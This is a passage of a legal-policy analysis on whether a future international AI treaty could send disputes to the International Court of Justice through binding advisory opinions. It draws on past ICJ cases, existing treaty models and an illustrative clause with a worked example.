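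#### Authorisation for each request

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a much weaker right. Under the agreement annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of* (2001), it must bring every request to the General Assembly, which "will decide upon" it under Article 96. The wording does not make clear whether the Assembly would authorise the organisation to approach the Court or ask the question itself. If the Assembly asked, it would not matter that the organisation is not a specialised agency.

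The agreement was also slow to conclude. The Assembly called for negotiations in May 1997, officials signed the text in October 2000, and the Assembly approved it in September 2001. The organisation has never used the procedure.

Case-by-case authorisation might reassure governments that distrust the treaty body, since that body would need a second vote to reach the Court. But it would let states outside the treaty decide whether its parties could obtain a ruling. A government accused of breaking the treaty could lobby nearly 200 UN members, many of which might have no stake in the dispute and prefer not to offend the accused government.

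In their agreements with the UN, the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation promise to give the Court the information it requires, subject to their arrangements for protecting confidential material. An AI body would probably need a similar provision, because it might hold unpublished details of companies' models, and governments would want to know before ratification whether these could be passed to the Court. Both agreements also exclude questions about the organisation's relations with the UN. An AI body with a similar exclusion could not ask the Court to settle a disagreement with the UN about their respective powers.

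#### Asking the Assembly or the Security Council

An AI treaty could do without authorisation and rely on its parties to propose a request in the General Assembly. This route needs no institutional agreement, and the Assembly can ask about military as well as civilian uses of AI. How long a request takes depends mainly on politics. The Assembly acted within weeks in 1988, when the United States was about to close the PLO's mission. By contrast, Vanuatu led a diplomatic campaign from 2019 to 2023 to secure a request about climate change, according to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263 in Support of the International Court*, an article from the ICLRC, a Russian law research centre. The Court gave its opinion in July 2025.

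The Security Council has requested only one opinion, in 1970, on South Africa's presence in Namibia. No member voted against it, so the vote did not test whether a permanent member could veto a request. Under the Charter, procedural decisions need any nine votes, while other decisions fail if a permanent member votes against them. Lawyers disagree about which rule applies to requests for an opinion. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, so the Council would be an unreliable route in any dispute involving either of them.

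### Treaty clauses that let a party start the process

The General Convention gives a state with a complaint against the UN no procedure for asking a UN organ to request an advisory opinion from the Court. Two later treaties let some parties ask an organ to request one, but neither obliges the organ to agree.

#### The 1986 Vienna Convention

The 1986 Vienna Convention applies the law of treaties to agreements that include international organisations. Article 66(2) deals with a narrow group of disputes, about whether a treaty is void because it conflicts with a peremptory norm. This is a rule, such as the prohibition of genocide, that states cannot set aside by agreement. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 VCLTIO* (1986) provides a procedure for each combination of parties:

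1. In a dispute between states, either side may take the case to the Court for a judgment.
2. A state in a dispute that involves an organisation may ask the General Assembly or the Security Council to request an opinion. Where appropriate, it may instead ask an organ of the organisation it is in dispute with, if that organisation has authorisation under Article 96. A state outside the UN can act through a UN member.
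3. If the UN or another authorised organisation is a party to the dispute, it may request an opinion itself.
4. An organisation without authorisation may ask through a UN member, in the same way as a state.
5. All parties to the dispute must accept the resulting opinion as decisive.
6. If the request "is not granted", any party may take the dispute to arbitration.

No treaty can oblige the Assembly to act, so the last step provides for arbitration. A hostile majority can keep the dispute from the Court but cannot prevent a binding decision. The words "is not granted" seem broad enough to cover a refusal by the Court as well as by a political organ. But the article sets no deadline for a response, so if an organ neither accepted nor rejected the proposal, the parties could end up arguing about whether arbitration was available yet.

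The arbitration procedure also prevents a party from blocking arbitration by refusing to name its arbitrator, as happened under Section 21 of the UN–US Headquarters Agreement. Each side has 60 days to appoint two arbitrators, and these four have another 60 days to choose a chairman. If anyone misses a deadline, the UN Secretary-General has 60 days to make the appointment. An uncooperative party could therefore delay the tribunal's formation only by some months.

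The Convention has not entered into force. It needs ratification or accession by 35 states, and organisations do not count towards that number. The status list in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) shows 32 states and 12 organisations as parties. Article 66(2) is a useful drafting model, but there is no practice to show how well it works.

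Hungary's reservation is unusual evidence about state consent because it rejected lawsuits under Article 66 but not the provisions on decisive opinions. No state has made this distinction in a reservation to Section 30 of the General Convention. Hungary took little risk, however, because the convention containing Article 66 was not in force, and it withdrew the reservation in December 1989.

The Netherlands' general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes that the parties have agreed to settle by another method. The Netherlands declared that the advisory procedures in Article 66 did not count as such a method, presumably so that they would not prevent lawsuits it had already agreed to. States with similar exceptions might want an AI treaty to settle this point expressly.

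#### The 1988 drug trafficking convention

The UN convention against drug trafficking has been in force since 1990, and nearly every state is a party. Article 32 requires the parties to a dispute to consult and try to settle it peacefully. If they fail, a state may refer a dispute with another state to the Court for decision.

A regional economic integration organisation, such as the European Union, cannot take part in a case before the Court. Article 32 therefore lets it ask ECOSOC, through a UN member, to request an advisory opinion, which the parties must treat as decisive. ECOSOC already has standing authorisation to request opinions, so the convention did not need to create a new requesting body. An AI treaty would probably need a similar provision, because the European Union regulates AI itself and might join alongside its member states.

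Article 32 is simpler than the Vienna Convention's procedure but has two gaps. It lets the regional organisation ask ECOSOC to request an opinion, but gives no equivalent right to a state in dispute with it. It also has no fallback if ECOSOC declines. ECOSOC can ask the Court only about questions within its activities, which is easier to show for drug control, a long-standing part of its work, than for military AI.

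When it joins the convention, a party may opt out of both the lawsuits and the decisive opinions. This makes the convention easier to accept, but the procedure then cannot be used against the governments that object to it.

### Should the Secretary-General be able to ask?

Stephen Schwebel, the judge who objected to the Court's handling of the PLO request in 1988, had earlier proposed that the General Assembly authorise the Secretary-General to request opinions. *Justice in International Law* (Schwebel, 1994) reprints the article that made this proposal. The Charter would not need amendment, because it classes the Secretariat as a principal organ of the UN and Article 96 lets the Assembly authorise such organs to request opinions. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked for the power in 1992, but the Assembly has not granted it.

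In the Malaysian dispute, this power would have let Kofi Annan send his own questions to the Court without waiting for ECOSOC. The judges would then have had to consider directly whether he had "exclusive authority" to decide that an expert was immune. ECOSOC's changes to the wording inconvenienced Annan but gave Malaysia some protection, since a body other than its opponent chose the question.

The objection would be weaker in a dispute between two parties to an AI treaty, because the UN would usually have no stake in the outcome. A Secretary-General could act faster than the Assembly and would not need a majority. But the question would have to fall within the Secretariat's activities, so the treaty would probably have to give the Secretary-General a real function, such as receiving complaints or mediating. Permanent members of the Security Council can also veto a Secretary-General's reappointment,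 which might make an incumbent reluctant to ask the Court about the United States or China.

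## Would a binding-opinion clause suit disputes about AI, and how could it be written?

Nobody appears to have proposed a binding-opinion clause for a treaty on AI. The texts published so far leave disputes to negotiation or to a council of governments. Such a clause could help with legal disagreements between a treaty body and a member if both can wait most of a year for an answer. It would help little if they disagree about technical facts or need a ruling within days.

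### What AI treaties and drafts provide

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is developed and used. States began signing it in Vilnius in September 2024. Under Article 29, parties in dispute must seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". They may also turn to the Conference of the Parties, which makes recommendations on interpretation and helps with the "friendly settlement" of disputes.

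Article 29 does not mention the International Court of Justice. Two states could still agree to take a dispute to the Court, but the European Union, which may also join the treaty, could not appear as a party. The Conference could not request an advisory opinion either, because the Council of Europe is a regional organisation outside the UN system. Article 34 forbids all reservations except one for federal states. Governments could easily accept having no reservation to Article 29, since it does not oblige them to follow anyone's ruling.

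A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, goes much further. MIRI wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the main purpose of the draft's fifteen articles is to reduce the risk of human extinction. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, monitor smaller ones and inspect suspected sites.

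Under Article XI of the draft, a party that suspects a violation notifies the other party, which must "acknowledge this notification within 36 hours, and provide clarification within 5 days". If this fails, the complaining party may ask the Executive Council to "assist in adjudicating and clarifying the concern". If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

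Article XI does not mention the Court. The commentary mentions it once, apparently to describe the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the article is partly based. The omission is probably not a considered rejection, since an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, came with a warning that its writers were "not well-versed in international law".

The Council that judges disputes would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could order a challenge inspection only by consensus. Either government could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and each would help judge complaints against itself. An outside ruling would be more impartial, but both governments would have to be willing to accept one.

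Other proposals contain less about disputes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists three more draft treaties that would create an international AI body. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) takes up China's July 2025 proposal for such a body and argues for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The post mentions "mechanisms for dispute resolution" but does not describe them. In June 2026 two leaders of the AI company OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*

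Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two expectations in this literature about what would follow a violation. One is sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, as under other treaties. The other is that the parties would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could switch it off. Both are responses to cheating, but a treaty also needs a way to deal with governments that disagree in good faith about what it requires.

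The United States and China have not yet produced a text that a court could interpret. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI, which the White House said would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) include no dispute procedure and use different names for the talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called the "AI Dialogue".

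Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

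### Which AI disputes would suit the Court?

The dispute over Param Cumaraswamy's immunity in Malaysia suited an advisory opinion because the two sides mostly agreed on the facts and disagreed about whether a treaty protected him. An AI treaty would produce some disputes like this.

The closest parallel would be a dispute over an inspector. Suppose an inspector visits a data centre and the host state then prosecutes her for stealing trade secrets. The treaty body would maintain that she had acted in the course of her duties. The Court answered almost the same question in 1999, and its opinion would create a presumption in favour of the body's position.

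The meaning of a defined threshold is also a legal question. Scher and colleagues' draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. It bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. A company might train a model in several stages, each below the limit, or continue training an old model. If the treaty's definitions are unclear about whether to add the stages together, the Court could decide that by interpreting the text. The judges would find it much harder to establish how many operations the company had used.

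A member might also argue that the treaty body had exceeded its powers. Under Article VIII of the draft, a Research Controls division would "interpret and clarify" which kinds of AI research are restricted. The article leaves most medical AI unrestricted, so a government could object if the division extended the restrictions to a medical project. Employers in the ILO similarly complained that the Committee of Experts had exceeded its powers on the right to strike. But the division could modify the definitions, so a ruling might not settle the matter for long. The ILO, for example, changed its convention on women's night work two years after the Permanent Court had interpreted it.

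Withdrawal from an AI agreement could also raise legal questions. Finke recommends letting states leave in extraordinary circumstances, but notes that such clauses have caused disputes. The UN, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. The Court could give an opinion on whether a state has met the conditions for leaving, though a government determined to leave might not wait for it.

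#### Disputes about facts

The Court is a poor choice for deciding whether a member has secretly trained a forbidden model. It has no inspectors or technical laboratory, and it depends on what governments and organisations submit.

The ICJ's 2025 opinion on Israel and UNRWA, *Obligations of Israel*, shows that disputed facts do not always prevent an answer. Some participants had argued that the Court would need to investigate contested and changing events. The Court held that it had enough information, some of which the UN, Israel and Palestine had supplied at its request. But the General Assembly had asked only what Israel's obligations were, so the Court did not have to decide whether Israel had violated them. An AI treaty body asking about a suspected training run would usually want to know whether a violation had occurred.

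#### Secret evidence

Much of the evidence under an agreement like MIRI's would come from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Governments would be reluctant to send it to the Court, whose procedure is fairly open. In the right-to-strike proceedings, according to the Court's opinion, participants could download one another's written statements from a web portal, and the public could read them once the hearings had begun. A treaty could let the requesting body leave secret material out of its request, but the judges might then lack the facts they need.

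#### Disputes that cannot wait

Scher and colleagues' draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. A state that refuses could delete files or move chips long before a court could meet. A court would also be too slow to stop a party that is about to attack a data centre and calls this a Protective Action. An opinion might help afterwards, when the parties disagree about whether the attack was "necessary and proportionate", as the draft requires.

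### How long would an opinion take?

The Court has taken from less than two months to two and a half years to deliver an advisory opinion after the vote to request it.

| Subject | Request adopted | Opinion delivered | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLO mission in New York | 2 March 1988 | 26 April 1988 | 55 |
| Cumaraswamy's immunity | 5 August 1998 | 29 April 1999 | 267 |
| Israel and UNRWA | 19 December 2024 | 22 October 2025 | 307 |
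| Right to strike | 10 November 2023 | 21 May 2026 | 923 |

The ILO's request took so long mainly because the hearings did not begin until 6 October 2025, more than a year after the 16 September 2024 deadline for final written comments. In the meantime the Court gave its opinion on climate change. It also answered the request about UNRWA seven months before the ILO's, although it had received it 13 months later. A treaty body can ask for urgent treatment, as the ILO did, but it cannot control the order in which the Court answers requests.

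The 1988 question was unusually narrow and urgent. An AI body with a well-defined question might reasonably plan to wait nine or ten months for an opinion, though it could take much longer.

That is slow by the standards of the AI proposals. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because developers have built a major AI data centre in about that time. Only the 1988 opinion would have arrived within four months. A member that expected to lose could therefore give notice when the treaty body requested an opinion, and leave before the Court delivered it.

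### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. The treaty body is called the Agency, and a Council of member states governs it. The clause works best if the UN General Assembly has already authorised the Council to request advisory opinions.

> 1. A difference exists when the Agency and a Party disagree about the interpretation or application of this Treaty, including the Agency's powers and immunities, and have not settled the matter within 30 days of a written notice from either.
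>
> 2. After the notice, either side may refer disputed facts to three technical experts, drawn by lot from a list the Parties have approved. The experts shall report within 45 days, and both sides shall accept their findings of fact.
>
> 3. If either side to a difference demands it, the Council shall request an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal questions involved. If the Council lacks authority, it shall ask the UN General Assembly to make the request. The Party concerned shall not vote in the Council. The Council shall submit each side's proposed questions and any report from the experts.
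>
> 4. The Agency and the Party shall accept the opinion as decisive and binding, and carry it out within 60 days. The Party shall ensure that its courts give effect to it.
>
> 5. From the date of the notice until the opinion or award, both sides shall preserve all relevant evidence and take no step that would defeat the purpose of a ruling. They shall comply with any interim measures that the Court or the arbitrators indicate.
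>
> 6. If no request has reached the Court within 60 days of the demand, or if the Court refuses the request for any reason, either side may refer the difference to arbitration. Each side shall name one arbitrator, and these two shall choose a third. The President of the International Court of Justice shall make any appointment still missing after 60 days. The award shall bind both sides.
>
> 7. No State may make a reservation to this Article, but a State may declare on joining that its differences with the Agency shall go directly to arbitration under paragraph 6.
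>
> 8. Withdrawal from this Treaty shall not affect a difference if either side gave notice of it before the withdrawal took effect.

#### Notice and fact-finding

Section 30 of the General Convention does not define a "difference", so parties can argue about whether a dispute exists at all, as happened over the PLO mission in 1988. A written notice and a 30-day limit on talks make the starting point clear. The limit also prevents negotiations from dragging on, as they did with Malaysia.

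In the Malaysian case, the Court relied on one side's account of the facts, and the experts are meant to prevent that. Scher and colleagues' draft provides for lists of approved inspectors, who would report only what is relevant to the agreement. The experts could work in the same way, examining secret records at the data centre and sending the Court only their conclusions.

#### The request and its effect

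Unlike Section 30, the illustrative clause lets either side require the Council to request an advisory opinion. A treaty can impose this duty on its own Council, but not on the General Assembly. The rule that the Party concerned does not vote is based on the practice of the League of Nations Council.

Both sides' questions go to the Court because the wording of the questions caused complaints in the Malaysian and IFAD cases. The judges could still rephrase the questions, and would answer only those that fall within the Agency's activities.

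Using both "decisive" and "binding" is probably redundant but harmless. The sentence on national courts is there because Malaysian courts treated the 1999 opinion unevenly. The state would probably need to pass legislation before any dispute arose.

Section 30 contains no interim duties. The idea comes from the UN–US Headquarters Agreement. The duty to preserve evidence applies even if the Court decides it cannot order provisional measures in advisory proceedings.

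#### Arbitration, reservations and withdrawal

The fallback to arbitration if nobody requests an advisory opinion comes from the 1986 Vienna Convention. Under the clause, the Court's President can fill any empty seat on the tribunal, so a party cannot block it by refusing to appoint an arbitrator, as the United States did in 1988.

The ban on reservations follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the clause is much stricter than that treaty's provision on advisory opinions. Letting governments go directly to arbitration is a compromise for those that distrust the Court. It would not satisfy governments that reject all compulsory rulings by outsiders, so negotiators might have to choose between a weaker clause and fewer members.

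The last paragraph prevents a member from escaping a dispute by leaving the treaty. The duty to accept an opinion continues even if the Court gives it after the member has left.

### A worked example

Suppose the Agency exists and a fictional state, Ruritania, has joined the treaty. One article allows inspectors to examine "records necessary to verify the scale of training". In March 2030 they ask to see the training records of Ruritania's largest AI company. These records show how much computing the company used, as well as its data and methods. Ruritania offers electricity bills and lists of chips instead. It argues that the treaty does not cover the training records because they contain trade secrets.

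- **11 March 2030:** The Agency gives Ruritania written notice. Ruritania must now ensure that the company keeps the records.
- **20 March:** The Agency asks the experts whether inspectors could measure the training run from electricity use and chip numbers alone.
- **10 April:** The 30 days for talks end without agreement.
- **3 May:** The experts report that these figures are too imprecise to show whether the run crossed the treaty's threshold.
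- **6 May:** The Agency's director demands a request for an advisory opinion.
- **28 May:** The Council votes to make the request, without Ruritania's vote. The Agency's question is whether "records" include training records. Ruritania's is whether it must disclose trade secrets.
- **19 February 2031:** The Court gives its opinion, if it takes as long as it did over Cumaraswamy.
- **20 April 2031:** The deadline for carrying out the opinion expires.

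The Court might advise that inspectors may see how much computing the company used, but that Ruritania may black out the data and methods. Each side would then have to accept the part it disliked.

The process would take just over 13 months. If the Court worked at its 1988 pace, the opinion would arrive on 22 July 2030, and at the pace of the strike case it would arrive on 6 December 2032. The company might have replaced the model long before then. The opinion would still be useful because it would settle what inspectors may see in Ruritania from then on, and other members would find it hard to defend a different reading. But if the Agency feared that the model was dangerous, it would need emergency powers elsewhere in the treaty.

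#### If Ruritania has rejected the Court

Ruritania cannot make a reservation to the illustrative clause, but it may have chosen arbitration when it joined. If it did, the Agency could refer the difference to arbitration on 6 May. If Ruritania did not appoint an arbitrator, the Court's President could complete the tribunal from 5 July.

The Agency would be worse off under a treaty that allowed Ruritania to exclude the whole procedure. If the General Assembly had authorized it, the Council could still request an ordinary opinion, as the UN did in its dispute with Romania over Dumitru Mazilu. Ruritania would not have to accept the Court's answer, although the article on inspections would still bind it.

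#### If the Agency lacks authority to ask

Without authorisation, the Council would have to turn to the General Assembly. The Assembly might well not act within 60 days, and arbitration would then become available on 5 July. The President could fill any empty seats from 3 September, about four months after the Agency's demand.

It would be more awkward if the Council had general authority but this question fell outside the Agency's activities. Ruritania might argue, for example, that the data centre was military and that the Agency dealt only with civilian AI. The World Health Organization waited almost three years to learn that the Court would not answer its question about nuclear weapons. The Agency could go to arbitration after a refusal, but it would have lost that time. It would do better to get a broad authorisation and ask a narrow question.

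#### If the dispute is between two states

Suppose instead that a neighbour, Freedonia, accuses Ruritania of breaking the treaty. The illustrative clause does not apply, because it covers only differences between the Agency and a member. Freedonia could ask the Agency to take up the complaint. If the Agency agreed with Freedonia and Ruritania rejected the Agency's reading of the treaty, there would be a genuine difference between the Agency and Ruritania. If the Agency had no position of its own, Ruritania could reasonably object that Freedonia was using the Agency to bring a lawsuit.

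Drafters could extend the clause to disputes between members. States may promise one another to accept an opinion, as Poland and Czechoslovakia did over Jaworzina in 1923. Each state could appoint a judge ad hoc, which Ruritania could not do in a difference with the Agency. But a standing clause for disputes between states would be new, and the judges might ask why two states that could litigate had chosen the advisory procedure instead.

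#### If Ruritania ignores the opinion

Ruritania would be in breach of the treaty, but Article 94 of the UN Charter would not help the Agency, so it would need its own penalties. The 1947 convention on specialised agencies offers a model, since it lets a state withhold a privilege that has been abused. An AI treaty could similarly let the Council suspend a member's vote or its access to shared computing after 60 days of non-compliance.

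Such penalties might persuade a small state that relied on the Agency for computing, but they would have less effect on the United States or China. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. An opinion would make refusing to comply more damaging to a state's reputation, because the government could no longer present its refusal as a reasonable reading of the treaty.

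### Would another procedure work better?

Negotiators could choose arbitration, an expert panel or an optional protocol that lets states sue one another before the Court. Each works best for a different kind of dispute.

| Procedure | Best use | Who can take part | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding-opinion clause | A legal question between the treaty body and a member | The body and the member | Slow, and needs authorisation from the UN |
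| Arbitration | A dispute that mixes law, facts and secret evidence | Any state or organisation that has agreed | Tribunals may interpret the same rule differently |
| Expert panel | A technical fact | Any state or organisation that has agreed | Experts have no special authority on legal questions |
| Optional protocol | A legal dispute between two states | Only states that have joined the protocol | The most important states may stay out |

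#### Arbitration

Arbitration has considerable advantages over an advisory opinion. It does not need the General Assembly's permission, and the Agency can take part as a full party. The arbitrators can sit in private, hear witnesses and decide the whole dispute, including compensation. The parties can also set a deadline for the award, which they cannot do for the Court.

The main argument for using the Court is that its opinions carry more authority than arbitral awards. An award binds only the two sides, and another tribunal might later interpret the same training threshold differently. Such inconsistency matters more in an AI treaty than in a dispute over one building, because all members need to know how much computing they may use. An opinion would not bind the other members either, but they and later tribunals would be much more likely to follow it. Governments that care most about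 speed and secrecy should probably prefer arbitration, while those that want one consistent interpretation have reason to prefer the Court.

#### Expert panels

Experts are better placed than judges to estimate the size of a training run. They can visit a data centre and test the equipment, and they can keep what they see confidential. But technical questions can be hard to separate from legal ones. For example, whether a run exceeded the limit may depend on the legal question of whether the treaty counts earlier training.

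The 1960 treaty between India and Pakistan on the Indus rivers sends certain technical questions to a neutral expert and other disputes to arbitration. An expert settled a disagreement about the Baglihar dam in 2007, after nearly two years. The two countries later disagreed over which procedure applied to two other hydroelectric projects. In 2022 the World Bank, which helps make the appointments, let both procedures go ahead, and India refused to take part in the arbitration.

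The illustrative clause reduces this risk by making the experts' work a preliminary step in a single procedure. Their findings of fact bind both sides, but the Court can still decide any legal point the experts assumed.

#### An optional protocol

An optional protocol is a separate treaty that members of the main treaty may choose to join. It can provide for contentious jurisdiction, which lets the states that join sue one another and obtain judgments with the full force of Article 94. This is the simplest solution for a dispute like the one between Freedonia and Ruritania, but it would not help the Agency.

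Germany brought the *LaGrand* case against the United States under a protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. The United States withdrew from that protocol in 2005, a year after losing a similar case to Mexico, but remained a party to the convention. An optional protocol keeps disagreements about the Court from driving states out of the main treaty, but it also lets a state stop future lawsuits without giving up the rest of the treaty.

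A binding-opinion clause could also go into an optional protocol. This would fit Völkerrechtsblog's post on a world AI organisation, which recommends a framework treaty followed by protocols so that obligations can grow as governments come to agree. If negotiators provided for lawsuits in one protocol and binding opinions in another, each government could accept either without the other. The lists of parties would then show whether states that refuse to be sued are willing to accept binding opinions, which the reservations to Section 30 leave unclear.
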